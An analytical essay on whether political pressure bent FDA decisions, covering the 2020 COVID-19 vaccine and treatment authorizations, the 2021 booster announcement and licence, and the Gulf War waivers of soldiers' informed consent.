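Accelerated approval saves time by putting off proof of benefit. In 2020 the American government tried to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly while still requiring that proof first. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments that began on 15 May, aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Vaccines had typically taken ten years or more to develop. The first Americans outside a trial were vaccinated on 14 December.

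In 2020 the FDA also issued emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for two COVID-19 treatments on much weaker evidence, after President Trump had publicly pushed for both. The vaccines and the treatments were subject to the same legal test under the same president, so comparing them helps show when pressure changes an agency's decision.

### Where Warp Speed found the time

A company normally finishes one phase of testing and studies the results before paying for the next. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the six companies in the programme overlapped these steps. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1.

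Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. Few would do this with only their own money, because many candidate vaccines fail and can't be sold. The government took on much of the financial risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, and had contracted for hundreds of millions of doses. The charity that paid for polio vaccine in 1954, before the trial results came in, had done the same on a smaller scale.

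| Step | Usual practice | In 2020 | Shortened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half the companies began human trials with some studies unfinished, often relying on data from similar vaccines | Partly; some finished later |
| Choosing a dose | Search for the smallest dose that works | One company skipped the search and picked a dose likely to work | Yes |
| Moving from phase 2 to phase 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Yes |
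| Phase 3 trial | Thousands of volunteers | Pfizer began enrolling on 27 July and had its first result on 8 November, with 43,538 volunteers | The trial was large, but infections were frequent |
| Safety follow-up after the last dose | As long as the agency requires | Median of about two months, continuing after authorization | No |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Yes |
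| FDA decision | Target of six to ten months for a new drug | 20 November to 11 December for Pfizer's vaccine | Yes |

Manufacturing early did not reduce the evidence, but some of the other ways of saving time did. The company that skipped the search for the smallest effective dose accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed. Another company ran no separate animal toxicology studies on its COVID-19 vaccine because it had already run more than ten on vaccines of the same type. All six companies still collected safety and antibody data from a small group of people before giving their vaccine to thousands.

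A rise in infections among the volunteers, which no official controlled, also sped up the trials. A vaccine trial produces a result when enough volunteers have fallen ill, and in the autumn of 2020 cases in Pfizer's trial rose from one or two a day to ten or more. Thirty more cases would have taken at least two weeks at the earlier rate and at most three days at the later one.

### Hydroxychloroquine

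Much of what is known about the pressure on the FDA in 2020 comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. In 2022, its Democratic majority published a report accusing the Trump White House of trying to make the agency do what it wanted. The majority had a partisan interest and chose which emails to print. But many of the details come from an interview with Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had appointed as FDA commissioner. Hahn had reason to say he resisted the pressure, but he had no obvious reason to help the Democrats.

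On 19 March 2020, with Hahn standing nearby, Trump said at a press conference that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, "could be a game changer" against COVID-19. Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients and demanded that doctors start using the drug immediately. Television hosts were also lobbying White House officials, one of whom forwarded their messages to Hahn. On 28 March the FDA issued an EUA for certain hospital patients. The subcommittee does not quote anyone ordering the agency to do so. A small, badly designed study might have been just enough to meet the legal test, which requires only a reasonable belief that a product "may be effective".

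Hydroxychloroquine prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000 per cent in March, mostly before the authorization, so the president's words affected patients without the FDA's help. In April Hahn's deputy warned that a study had found the closely related drug chloroquine potentially unsafe, and the FDA told the public that both drugs could disturb the heart's rhythm. On 15 June, 11 weeks after issuing the EUA, the agency revoked it because the drugs were unlikely to work and their benefits did not outweigh the risks. It did not need the notice, meeting and appeals that withdrawing an accelerated approval can involve.

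Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, then tried to get the EUA back. His volunteer medical adviser, Steven Hatfill, drafted a new request and gave it to the Henry Ford Health System, a Detroit hospital group, to submit as its own. Hatfill told a doctor there, "NEVER mention the White House together with my name." The FDA refused the request in August. Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro's pressure had probably been inappropriate.

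The pressure was at least as strong in the summer as in March, but by August Hahn could cite trials. In March nobody had good data on the drug, so it was hard for an official to explain why a desperate country should not have it.

### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and contains their antibodies. Doctors generally considered it safe. Hahn said the FDA had wanted randomised trials but could not persuade academic researchers to run them, so in April it set up an expanded access programme with the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group. The programme gave plasma to patients but had no untreated group for comparison.

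By late July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, objected that the evidence of benefit was too weak, and the FDA went back for more data. According to press reports, Trump told Collins "you doctors are killing me!" and wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August, three days before the Republican convention. When that day passed, Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of stalling. Hahn called Trump on 22 August to say that a decision was near or already made.

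That evening Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine and biologics centre, sent Hahn the new analysis. Seven days after treatment, survival had improved by 35 per cent in relative terms among patients who received antibody-rich plasma, compared with those who received weaker plasma. The figure applied only to patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis. The FDA issued the EUA the next morning, and the White House arranged a press conference for that day.

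Hahn said at the press conference that if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. If ten of every 100 patients on weak plasma died, a 35 per cent relative reduction would save three or four of them, about a tenth as many as Hahn had said. Trump and the health secretary, Alex Azar, also gave the 35 per cent figure without explaining the comparison. Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without clearing the statement with the administration. The health department soon told the FDA to cancel the contract of the consultant who had advised the apology.

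Some career scientists at the FDA had favoured an EUA for plasma before the president's outburst, and Marks got the extra analysis that the agency had been waiting for, so they were not simply overruled. Political influence was clearer in the announcement, where the government's three most prominent speakers on the subject exaggerated what a weak comparison had found. That November, GAO reviewed the FDA's COVID-19 authorizations in *COVID-19 Vaccine and Therapeutic Efforts* and called for more transparency about them.

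### A floor for efficacy and two months for safety

For vaccines, the FDA asked for far more evidence than the law required. In June 2020 it announced that it would consider an EUA for a vaccine that was at least 50 per cent effective, meaning that vaccinated people would fall ill at no more than half the rate of people given a placebo. That summer it also decided that companies should watch volunteers for side effects for a median of two months after the final dose, so that at least half the volunteers would have that much follow-up. Hahn said the agency chose the period after looking at how soon vaccine side effects had usually appeared in the past, and that it told the companies informally while they were designing their trials.

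Companies also had to supply safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2020). KUNC (2020) reported that the agency wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group. Without them, reviewers could not tell whether the vaccine prevented severe illness.

Two months of follow-up was still a compromise. FDA slides prepared for the vaccine advisers listed what longer follow-up could add, including evidence on severe disease, long-term safety, and whether fading immunity might make a later infection worse (FDA). Marks told Hahn that the World Health Organization's proposed criteria were stricter than the FDA's.

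The agency sent its written guidance to the health department and the White House in September. Because the vaccines then in large trials needed two doses, weeks apart, the rule would push any authorization past the election on 3 November. Hahn told the subcommittee that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and other officials objected to the 60-day requirement, and that Azar's staff questioned its scientific basis. Hahn refused to change the text, partly because any change would leak and "further reduce vaccine confidence". On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

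Paul Mango, the health department's deputy chief of staff for policy, was one of the department officials who questioned Hahn. GAO's chart of Warp Speed's leadership lists that post in the programme's senior team, and Azar co-chaired its executive board. The people responsible for delivering vaccines on time were therefore also in a position to press the agency that reviewed the vaccines.

In the same month, nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines jointly pledged not to request an EUA until a phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. They had a commercial reason, since polls suggested that many people would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed. The pledge did not mention two months of follow-up, but it made early authorization harder because the FDA could hardly authorize a vaccine without the company's data.

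On 29 September Marks warned Hahn that the uncertainty over the guidance was causing more problems than a decision either way would. That day Marks circulated a draft briefing paper for the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, with an appendix listing the advice the agency had already given companies, including the two-month median. Hahn told the White House that the paper was coming but did not ask permission, and the FDA published it on 6 October. Hours later Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved, and the FDA issued it that day. Two unnamed officials told KUNC that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had only gone through review, which is hard to reconcile with what the president had said on 23 September.

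The White House could delay the guidance but not the requirement itself, which the companies had known about since the summer. Publishing the guidance let outsiders judge any later authorization against a written rule. Ten days later, Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that confidence in a vaccine would depend on the rigour of such criteria (*Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, 2020). At a public meeting that month, Gruber asked the outside advisers whether the agency had struck the right balance between safety and speed, and the consumer representative questioned the two-month median (RAPS).

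### What the trial found

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech planned the final analysis of their trial for when 164 volunteers had caught COVID-19. If the two groups were the same size, the vaccine would pass with about 111 of those cases in the placebo group and 53 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 52 per cent. An independent committee could review the results earlier, but the vaccine then had to show higher efficacy to pass, because a small number of cases can mislead. Science reported that at the first planned review, at 32 cases, the vaccine needed an efficacy of at least 76.9 per cent, which meant no more than six cases in the vaccine group. A vaccine that was exactly 50 per cent effective would still have met that standard about one time in 18.

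The first interim analysis in fact came at 94 cases and showed that Pfizer's vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. The analyses behind the December EUAs showed about 95 per cent efficacy for both Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. A later FDA statistical review, released by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024), counted one severe case among people given Pfizer's vaccine and 21 in the placebo group.

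These results were so far above the 50 per cent floor that the FDA never had to apply it to a borderline product under pressure. A vaccine that was 48 per cent effective in December, with Americans dying in large numbers, would have tested the agency much harder.

The two-month rule did delay applications. Pfizer learned on 8 November that its vaccine worked but did not apply until 20 November, when it had enough follow-up. In the earlier example, an epidemic kills 2,000 people a day, 800 of them from a high-risk group that gets the vaccine first. Delaying every injection by 12 days would cause up to 9,600 more deaths in that group (12 × 800). The number would be smaller if companies stockpiled doses during the wait and clinics could then vaccinate faster. In return, reviewers got more safety data on a new kind of vaccine that the government meant to give to nearly everybody. A six-month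 wait would have been much harder for the FDA to justify.

### Harms the trial was too small to find

About 21,800 people in Pfizer's trial received the vaccine. If none of them had a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 7,000. In January 2021 the CDC reported 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At Pfizer's rate, the roughly 43,500 vaccine doses in its trial would have produced about half a case. The companies had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Longer follow-up would not have helped detect anaphylaxis, because more than 70 per cent of the cases began within 15 minutes of the injection.

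Heart inflammation was even harder to detect because it mainly affected young men. If young men made up a tenth of those vaccinated, the trial could easily have missed a harm that affected one in 700 of them. By the summer of 2021, according to National Review's *Injecting Politics into Vaccines*, FDA reviewers were weighing this risk as they considered Pfizer's vaccine for a full licence. In April 2021 European regulators listed unusual blood clots as a rare side effect of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, another Warp Speed product, after eight serious cases were reported in the United States, one of them fatal (BioWorld). One of the eight cases had occurred in a trial, but doctors can learn little from a single case.

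As with swine flu in 1976, mass vaccination and a system for reporting side effects revealed the harms. Within weeks, the FDA updated its fact sheets for patients to warn of severe allergic reactions. Longer trials would mainly have shown how long protection lasted and whether any harms appeared late.

### 11 December

Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to the White House the same day. The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December to discuss Pfizer's application. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to go ahead.

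Early the next morning Trump publicly told Hahn to "get the dam vaccines out NOW". Meadows then called Hahn, who later told the subcommittee that the call was "very demonstrative". Hahn said Meadows began a remark that might have been about Hahn's job as commissioner, broke it off, and hung up when asked to explain. Newspapers reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. The FDA authorized it that evening.

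Hahn's account is milder than the newspaper reports, and neither suggests that the threat changed the decision. Hahn says the agency had decided the night before. At most, the threat brought the paperwork forward by a few hours. It could still do harm, because it made a decision the FDA had based on good evidence look like one made under orders. Hahn later urged serious thought about making the FDA independent of the health department, whose officials could reverse its scientific decisions.

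### Did someone hold the result back?

On 9 November 2020, the day Pfizer announced its first result, Trump wrote that the FDA and the Democrats had not wanted him to have "a Vaccine WIN" before the election. Joel Zinberg, a former economist in Trump's White House, wrote in National Review that it had "long seemed clear" that some Democrats and their allies had pressed the agency and Pfizer to wait, but he gave no evidence.

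Part of the complaint is well supported. Pfizer had planned to look at its results after 32 cases, and at the end of September its chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still predicting an answer by late October. After discussions with the FDA, the company then dropped the 32-case look and made 62 cases the minimum. While it negotiated the change, it stopped testing volunteers' swabs for the virus (Fortune (2020)). It resumed testing on or about 3 November, election day, when the FDA approved the new plan. Five days later it had 94 confirmed cases.

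The companies said at the time that they had paused testing because the old plan would have obliged them to report results if they confirmed 32 cases before the FDA approved the change. Outside experts had already criticised 32 cases as too few, and Pfizer's head of vaccine research said the FDA had "strongly recommended" a later analysis. Infections were rising so fast that the extra cases would arrive within days. Both companies denied any political motive, and Science found no evidence of one. But the vaccine was so effective that an analysis at 32 cases would almost certainly have shown that it worked, and Americans might have heard the news before they voted if the laboratory had kept testing.

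On 16 October, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, announced that the FDA's rule requiring two months of safety follow-up meant the company could not apply until the third week of November, and it applied that week. Even without the rule, authorization before the election would have been very unlikely. On 27 October Bourla said the trial had not yet reached the 32 cases needed for its first interim analysis, and the FDA later took three weeks to review the application.

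The allegation returned in March 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that federal prosecutors in New York were looking into it. The prosecutors' information came from GSK, a rival drug company that had hired Philip Dormitzer, a former head of vaccine research at Pfizer. According to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020*, GSK told Congress that Dormitzer had asked soon after the 2024 election to move to Canada because he feared being investigated, and had said that the vaccine's timing "wasn't a coincidence".

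In May 2025 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee announced that senior Pfizer executives appeared to have "conspired to withhold data". GSK's own account was narrower. In a subpoena letter to Dormitzer, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted GSK as reporting that Pfizer's three most senior researchers were involved in a decision to slow testing so that it would not finish before the election. According to GSK, Dormitzer said that Pfizer had not held back completed results, and he did not implicate Bourla.

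The decision to slow testing that GSK described closely resembles the pause in testing swabs that Pfizer had acknowledged in 2020. GSK's account mainly adds a motive, and the evidence for that motive is GSK's report of conversations with an employee, Dormitzer, who disputes it. Even if Dormitzer did say it, Pfizer's executives might have wanted to keep their vaccine out of an election fight without wishing to help either candidate.

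Dormitzer had said in the spring that the Pfizer team did everything it could to reach the FDA as soon as possible. The committee ordered Dormitzer to testify on 22 July 2025. A week before that date, Dormitzer wrote to the committee that the idea of a plot against Trump's re-election was a "false conspiracy theory" (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025)). Neither the committee nor the prosecutors appear to have published any findings since.

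## Does a public promise bend the review? The booster announcement of 2021

In 2020 the White House held up the FDA's vaccine guidance for weeks, but the companies already knew the rules. The 2021 dispute began on 18 August, when the Biden administration publicly promised that Americans would start receiving booster shots, a third dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, in the week of 20 September. The FDA had not yet reviewed the extra dose, and Pfizer did not complete its application until the week after the announcement.

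Eight health officials signed the booster plan. Walensky, Woodcock and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Statement from HHS Public Health and Medical Experts*, made it subject to an independent FDA evaluation and to recommendations from the CDC's outside advisers, but also wrote, "we conclude that a booster shot will be needed". Rochelle Walensky was director of the CDC and Janet Woodcock was acting commissioner of the FDA, so the heads of both agencies had announced a conclusion that their staff and advisers were about to examine.

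The officials announced a conclusion and a date before the review ended, but they did not announce an authorization. Whether they bent the standard therefore depends on whether the reviewers could still reach a different conclusion.

### The licence of 23 August

The leaders of the FDA's vaccine office, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, had already lost an argument that summer about how quickly to license Pfizer's vaccine. Krause (2024), in *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D*, told a House subcommittee how the target date for full licensure kept moving earlier. Pfizer finished applying on 16 May 2021, and the FDA's timetable for priority reviews gave the agency until 16 January 2022. In June the office agreed with Peter Marks, who oversaw it as head of the vaccine and biologics centre, to aim for mid-October. In early July Marks asked for an earlier date, and the office offered 15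 September.

Marks thought this was reasonable at first, then asked for details. Gruber replied on 15 July that reviewers had far more data to examine than for the emergency use authorization (EUA), and still had to assess reports of heart inflammation. Any date also depended on how quickly Pfizer answered questions. A day later Gruber added that even finishing by 15 September would leave the centre no time to test the vaccine in its own laboratories. The law doesn't require those tests, but the centre often runs them on new kinds of vaccine.

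On 19 July Woodcock and Marks took the review away from Gruber and Krause, and Marks ran it himself. The FDA granted the licence on 23 August, 23 days before the office's target. According to Krause, Woodcock and Marks gave three reasons for hurrying: the Delta variant was driving up cases, hesitant people might accept a licensed vaccine, and they believed states could not require vaccination without a licence.

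These reasons concern public health, not whether a vaccine is safe and effective. At the House Judiciary Committee's *Follow the Science?* (2024) hearing, the chair read out Gruber's earlier testimony that mandates had never come up in a vaccine licence before.

Mandates followed the licence at once. *Wenstrup Investigates FDA's Rushed Approval of the COVID-19 Vaccine*, a Republican press release from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, quotes Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's pledge of 9 August to make the vaccine compulsory for the armed forces by mid-September or on licensure, whichever came first. Troops could refuse a vaccine that had only an EUA unless the president waived that right, so the licence removed an obstacle to the mandate. Austin signed the order on 24 August.

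### The House report of 2024

In June 2024 the Republican majority on a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Thomas Massie of Kentucky published a 29-page staff report on these events. It accused the administration of pressing the FDA to cut corners and lower its standards, according to *FDA Hid COVID Shot Side Effects* (2024) in Heartland Daily News, a conservative outlet. *Biden Admin Ignored Vaccine Safety Protocols To Fast-Track Its Covid Shot Mandates* (2024) in The Federalist, also conservative, quoted the staff's claim that Woodcock and Marks removed the experts who had voiced concerns and finished by a deadline "that the Biden White House had set".

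Krause's testimony confirms the removal, but the evidence for a White House deadline is weaker. Krause inferred outside pressure from the talk of mandates, and told the hearing that the evidence for a link was circumstantial. Austin's pledge came three weeks after the removal, and its mid-September deadline matched the date the vaccine office had already offered, so the Pentagon could have had a licensed vaccine on time without any change in the review.

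Massie also told the House Judiciary Committee that Marks had talked to Woodcock about having to live up to Operation Warp Speed. If so, part of the pressure may have come from a wish within the centre to match its success in 2020.

The claim that the FDA lowered its standards has less support. Krause, whom the report treats as a victim, told the hearing that the agency had ultimately evaluated the vaccine thoroughly. Marks had testified that "there were no corners cut". Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, said every witness in the investigation had called the review complete and rigorous. Gruber's objection was mainly about the time needed to settle which further studies Pfizer must run on heart inflammation and on children.

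Anyone over 16 could already get the vaccine under the emergency use authorization, so three more weeks of review would not have kept it from people who wanted it. Those weeks mattered more to people whose employers or commanders were about to require it.

Krause's most persuasive criticism is that the FDA skipped or delayed steps that would have let outsiders check its decision. Krause argued that if the aim was public confidence, the agency could have held a public advisory committee meeting, which the mid-October target would have allowed. It could also have published the summary of its review promptly, instead of on 8 November. The agency gave up this scrutiny to save a modest amount of time, and Bailey and Wilson found no jump in first vaccinations after the licence.

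### What officials knew about waning protection

Officials presented their evidence for boosters at a White House (2021) briefing on 18 August. Among more than 10 million New Yorkers, the vaccines' effectiveness against infection had fallen from 92 per cent in May to 80 per cent by late July. In Mayo Clinic data, it fell from 76 to 42 per cent for Pfizer's vaccine and from 86 to 76 per cent for Moderna's. In nursing homes, effectiveness fell from 75 to 53 per cent.

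Protection against severe illness had held up. Walensky said effectiveness against hospital admission remained high in both the New York and Mayo Clinic data, even while Delta was spreading. A separate study of hospital patients found no decline up to 24 weeks after vaccination, but only about 7 per cent of the sequenced samples were Delta. Israeli reports, however, suggested that people vaccinated early faced a higher risk of severe disease. The officials were therefore acting on a forecast that protection against severe disease would weaken too.

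The cause of the decline was also uncertain. In a study of health workers and other frontline staff, vaccine effectiveness fell from 92 per cent before Delta to 64 per cent with it, regardless of how long ago people had been vaccinated. This suggested that the new variant was at least partly responsible, not just the passage of time. Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser, said that a third dose raised antibody levels at least tenfold, which might help whatever the cause. But antibody levels are a surrogate endpoint and did not show how many hospital admissions a booster would prevent.

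Specialists could accept the same data and still disagree about boosters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one unvaccinated adult in 1,000 would enter hospital with COVID-19 over a winter. If two doses prevent 90 per cent of those admissions and a booster raises that to 95 per cent, 20,000 boosters prevent one admission. The same 20,000 doses, given as two-dose courses to 10,000 unvaccinated people, would prevent nine.

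Among older people with 20 times the average adult's risk, 20,000 boosters would prevent 20 admissions. A side effect that put one recipient in 20,000 in hospital would cancel the benefit for the average adult but barely weaken the case for boosting older people.

### Two departures and an article

Gruber submitted her resignation on 27 August and Krause followed on 30 August. The FDA confirmed the departures on 31 August without giving a reason, and Marks also became acting head of the vaccine office, according to BioPharma Dive.

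Press reports attributed the resignations to the booster plan. *2 top FDA officials resigned over the Biden administration's booster-shot plan* (Collman, 2021) summarised accounts from unnamed current and former officials. One former FDA leader said the two officials thought the CDC was making decisions that belonged to the FDA, and that the announcement was the final straw. A current official attributed the departures to differences with Marks. The two explanations are compatible, since Marks had taken over their review a month before the announcement.

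On 13 September Krause, Gruber and 16 other specialists published an article on boosters in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They reviewed 93 studies and found that protection against severe disease was not waning, even against Delta. They concluded that the general population did not yet need boosters, though some groups, perhaps older people and those with weak immune systems, might benefit. They also argued that the doses would save more lives if they went to unvaccinated people. In response to similar complaints, the administration said it had enough vaccine for every American and had already shipped more than 115 million doses abroad.

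After the article appeared, Marks removed Gruber from managing the FDA advisory committee's meeting on boosters, due four days later. Krause presented this as another sidelining, but Marks had an arguable reason, because Gruber had publicly taken a position on an application her own office was reviewing, much as Woodcock had done in August. Marks wasn't neutral either, having told members of Congress on 15 September that the evidence of waning immunity was "irrefutable" and that Israel had "very compelling data" on boosters, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *FDA Briefs Select Subcommittee Members on Current Vaccine Landscape* (2021).

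### The votes

The FDA's outside advisers met on 17 September. At Marks's invitation, Israeli researchers presented data that the committee had not received in advance and the vaccine office had not reviewed. Krause says that later analysis found the data misleading because the people who got boosters were healthier to begin with, which made the boosters look more effective than they were.

The committee voted 16 to 2 that Pfizer's trial data did not support approving a booster for everyone aged 16 and over. It then voted 18 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 65 and over and others at high risk of severe illness. The first vote concerned full approval and the second an emergency use authorization (EUA), which has a different standard. The first vote therefore showed that the data fell short of the licensing standard, but not that boosters were useless for younger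 adults.

| When, in 2021 | Who | Boosters for |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Eight health officials, subject to review | All adults, eight months after their second dose |
| 17 September | FDA's outside advisers | People 65 and over or at high risk of severe illness, six months after their second dose |
| The following week | FDA | The same groups, plus adults whose work or institution exposes them to the virus |
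| The same week | CDC's outside advisers | Older and medically vulnerable people, but not workers on grounds of exposure alone |
| 24 September | Walensky | The groups the FDA had authorized, including exposed workers |
| November | FDA | All adults |

Walensky overruled the CDC's committee openly and gave reasons. At a White House (2021) briefing on 24 September, she said that hospitals in parts of the country were full and that withholding boosters from frontline workers would worsen inequalities, because many of them came from the communities COVID-19 had hit hardest. The FDA's advisers had supported including people with high exposure at work, so she was siding with one expert panel against another.

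Outside specialists kept objecting. In early October several of them, including some who had advised Biden's transition team, privately urged health officials to drop the plan to offer boosters to all adults, according to a Politico story summarised in KFF Health News' *At FDA, Rifts Grow Over Booster Shots* (2021). The FDA extended boosters to all adults in November, about two months after the promised date.

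The agency later decided some booster questions without its advisers. In a letter to Woodcock, Republican congressman James Comer (2022) complained that the FDA had authorized boosters for 16- and 17-year-olds in December and for 12- to 15-year-olds in January without convening the committee. He argued that the panel had already rejected boosters for teenagers and that the data had not changed. But the September vote had covered everyone aged 16 and over, and by January the Omicron variant was spreading, so the agency had good reason to ask the committee again.

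### Was the announcement pressure?

Administration officials defended the announcement. Jeffrey Zients, the White House's COVID-19 coordinator, said that the country's leading health officials, including the heads of the FDA and CDC, had made the decision and that it depended on the agencies' reviews. Officials also told BioPharma Dive and others that early notice helped states and counties prepare. Marks told members of Congress that the White House had not pressed the FDA to approve boosters for everyone, and that the plan was "always contingent" on the agency's approval.

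If the health officials devised the plan themselves, the White House did not dictate it, but reviewers still faced pressure because their own commissioner had publicly announced a conclusion. Krause told Congress that a one-month deadline for an application the FDA had not yet received "created the impression of pressure", and that Woodcock and Marks had already shown what happened to people who disagreed. Woodcock was only acting commissioner, and Krause thinks officials who hope for the permanent post are especially vulnerable to political influence. Nobody has shown that this affected Woodcock's decision.

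The September decision is the best evidence that the review could still go against the plan, because the FDA refused to authorize boosters for all adults a month after its own head had announced them. Krause, a severe critic of the process, agrees that the agency "ultimately followed the science" in that first authorization and that an EUA was the right route for boosters. Nadler cited the November date as proof that the agency had not given in. But the announcement made the FDA's ordinary, narrower decision look like a retreat. Krause thinks such episodes contributed to the fall in public trust, though a survey he cites also found other causes, including conflicting recommendations.

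### Omicron and hindsight

Scientists identified Omicron in late November, after the FDA had opened boosters to all adults. Andrew Pavia, an infectious disease doctor who testified alongside Krause in 2024, said that hospitals were overwhelmed that winter and that the death toll could have been higher without boosters. Krause agreed that boosters reduced symptomatic illness, but for a shorter time than one would like.

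Omicron could make boosters much more valuable. In the earlier example, if a new variant cut the protection of two doses against hospital admission from 90 to 60 per cent, and a booster restored it to 90, then 20,000 boosters would prevent six admissions among average adults instead of one. A booster campaign already under way would also have protected people sooner than one started after Omicron appeared.

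Even if boosters saved many lives that winter, the officials' August prediction was only partly right. They had expected protection against severe disease to fade, and could not have known that a very different variant would arrive in three months. Without Omicron, the same decision might have brought most younger adults little benefit. The *Lancet* article's claim that the general population did not yet need boosters could have been right in September and out of date by December.

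The administration could have prepared for boosters without promising them to everyone, much as Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have done with the swine flu vaccine. In August 2021 officials could have told states to get ready to vaccinate older people first, and left the start date and the eligible groups to the reviewers. Older Americans would probably have lost nothing, because the FDA authorized their boosters in the week the administration had promised.

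## When the government is both user and judge: military waivers of informed consent

Civilians who doubted the case for boosters in 2021 could decline them, but soldiers have less choice because military regulations can require them to accept medical care that protects their own lives or other people's health. The law normally requires a soldier's consent, however, if a product is investigational. The Pentagon faced that requirement in the 1991 Gulf War and again with its anthrax vaccine. Both times the FDA had to rule on the matter, and it answered to the same president as the Pentagon.

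### Why the Pentagon asked for an exception

Nobody yet knows whether an investigational product works or what harm it does, so the law leaves the decision to the person taking it. The 1962 law made an exception where consent was "not feasible", but the FDA had read those words narrowly. The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) describes rules that let a doctor go ahead without consent only if the patient faced death and could not communicate, no standard treatment was equally good, and there was no time to reach a representative. These conditions might cover an unconscious patient but not a healthy soldier.

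After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American troops gathered in Saudi Arabia. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish civilians, and the Pentagon wanted to give the troops two investigational products. The first, pyridostigmine bromide, is a tablet that makes the standard nerve gas antidotes work better if taken before an attack. The FDA had approved it in much larger doses for a muscle disease. The second, botulinum toxoid, is a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism, and laboratory workers had received it for more than 20 years. Exposing volunteers to the weapons would have been unethical, so all the evidence that the tablets would work against nerve gas came from animals.

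The Pentagon could have argued that Congress had not written the drug laws with war in mind, and issued its own rules. According to *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research organisation RAND, the Pentagon decided not to act without the FDA's agreement. At a meeting on 30 August, FDA officials asked who would decide if the Pentagon wanted to deploy a product that the FDA thought unsuitable, but the meeting ended without an answer.

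### The argument for compulsion

Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defence for health, made the military's case in a letter of 30 October. He argued that if a soldier refused protection against nerve gas, the commander could not excuse the soldier from the mission, and it would be indefensible "to send the soldier unprotected into danger". The refusal would also endanger the rest of the unit.

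If one soldier in ten refused the tablets, about a third of four-person tank crews would have at least one unprotected member, and a platoon of 30 would have only a 4 per cent chance of everyone being protected. Nerve gas and botulinum toxin don't spread from person to person like an infection, but soldiers in a unit depend on one another, so one unprotected member can endanger the rest. A driver who collapses during an attack, for example, can get the whole crew killed.

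This argument is strong if the product works, but whether an investigational product works is still in doubt. If it has an unexpected side effect, compulsion exposes everyone in the crew to it at once. The argument also relied on a loose reading of "feasible". The troops had months in Saudi Arabia before the fighting began, so officers had time to ask for consent, but the Pentagon could not accept a refusal.

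The FDA accepted the Pentagon's reasoning and published a new rule on 21 December, less than eight weeks after the letter. The rule let the commissioner waive consent for a particular product in a particular military operation. An ethics board had to approve the waiver first, and the commissioner had to find that there was no satisfactory alternative and that withholding the product would be against the soldiers' interests. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed.

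The FDA changed its standard openly, publishing the new rule and its reasons, but the rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public had until 22 January to comment. By 8 January the agency had already granted waivers for both products. Its review still had some effect. Reviewers noticed that Army manuals implied that studies in people had proved the tablets effective, and the Pentagon wrote a corrected information sheet.

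### *Doe v. Sullivan*

On 11 January an anonymous soldier in Saudi Arabia, represented by lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen, sued. Judge Stanley Harris dismissed the case 20 days later, holding mainly that courts should not review a military decision. A separate law barred the Pentagon from spending money on research on people without their consent, but Harris held that the purpose was "military, not scientific".

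The Gulf War was over by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Doe v. Sullivan* in July 1991. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because the war had ended and the troops were home. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, replied that the dispute could easily recur and would probably end each time before a court could decide it. The Pentagon did not have to announce its waiver requests, so soldiers might not learn of a waiver until they had taken the drug.

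Ginsburg also rejected Harris's view that the court should not review the rule. The soldier was challenging a civilian agency's reading of a civilian law, not an order from a superior officer.

The soldier still lost. Doe argued that consent was "not feasible" only when a patient was unable to give it, as the FDA's own rules had implied until December. The court found the words ambiguous and, under the doctrine of the time, accepted the agency's reading because it was reasonable. The constitutional claim failed because it challenged the whole rule, which meant Doe had to show that no use of it could be lawful. The ruling left the protection of soldiers largely to the FDA's judgment.

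### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine. One Army corps told 41,650 soldiers to take it, and about half had side effects. Most of the side effects were tolerable, but they led to 483 visits to clinics and aid stations.

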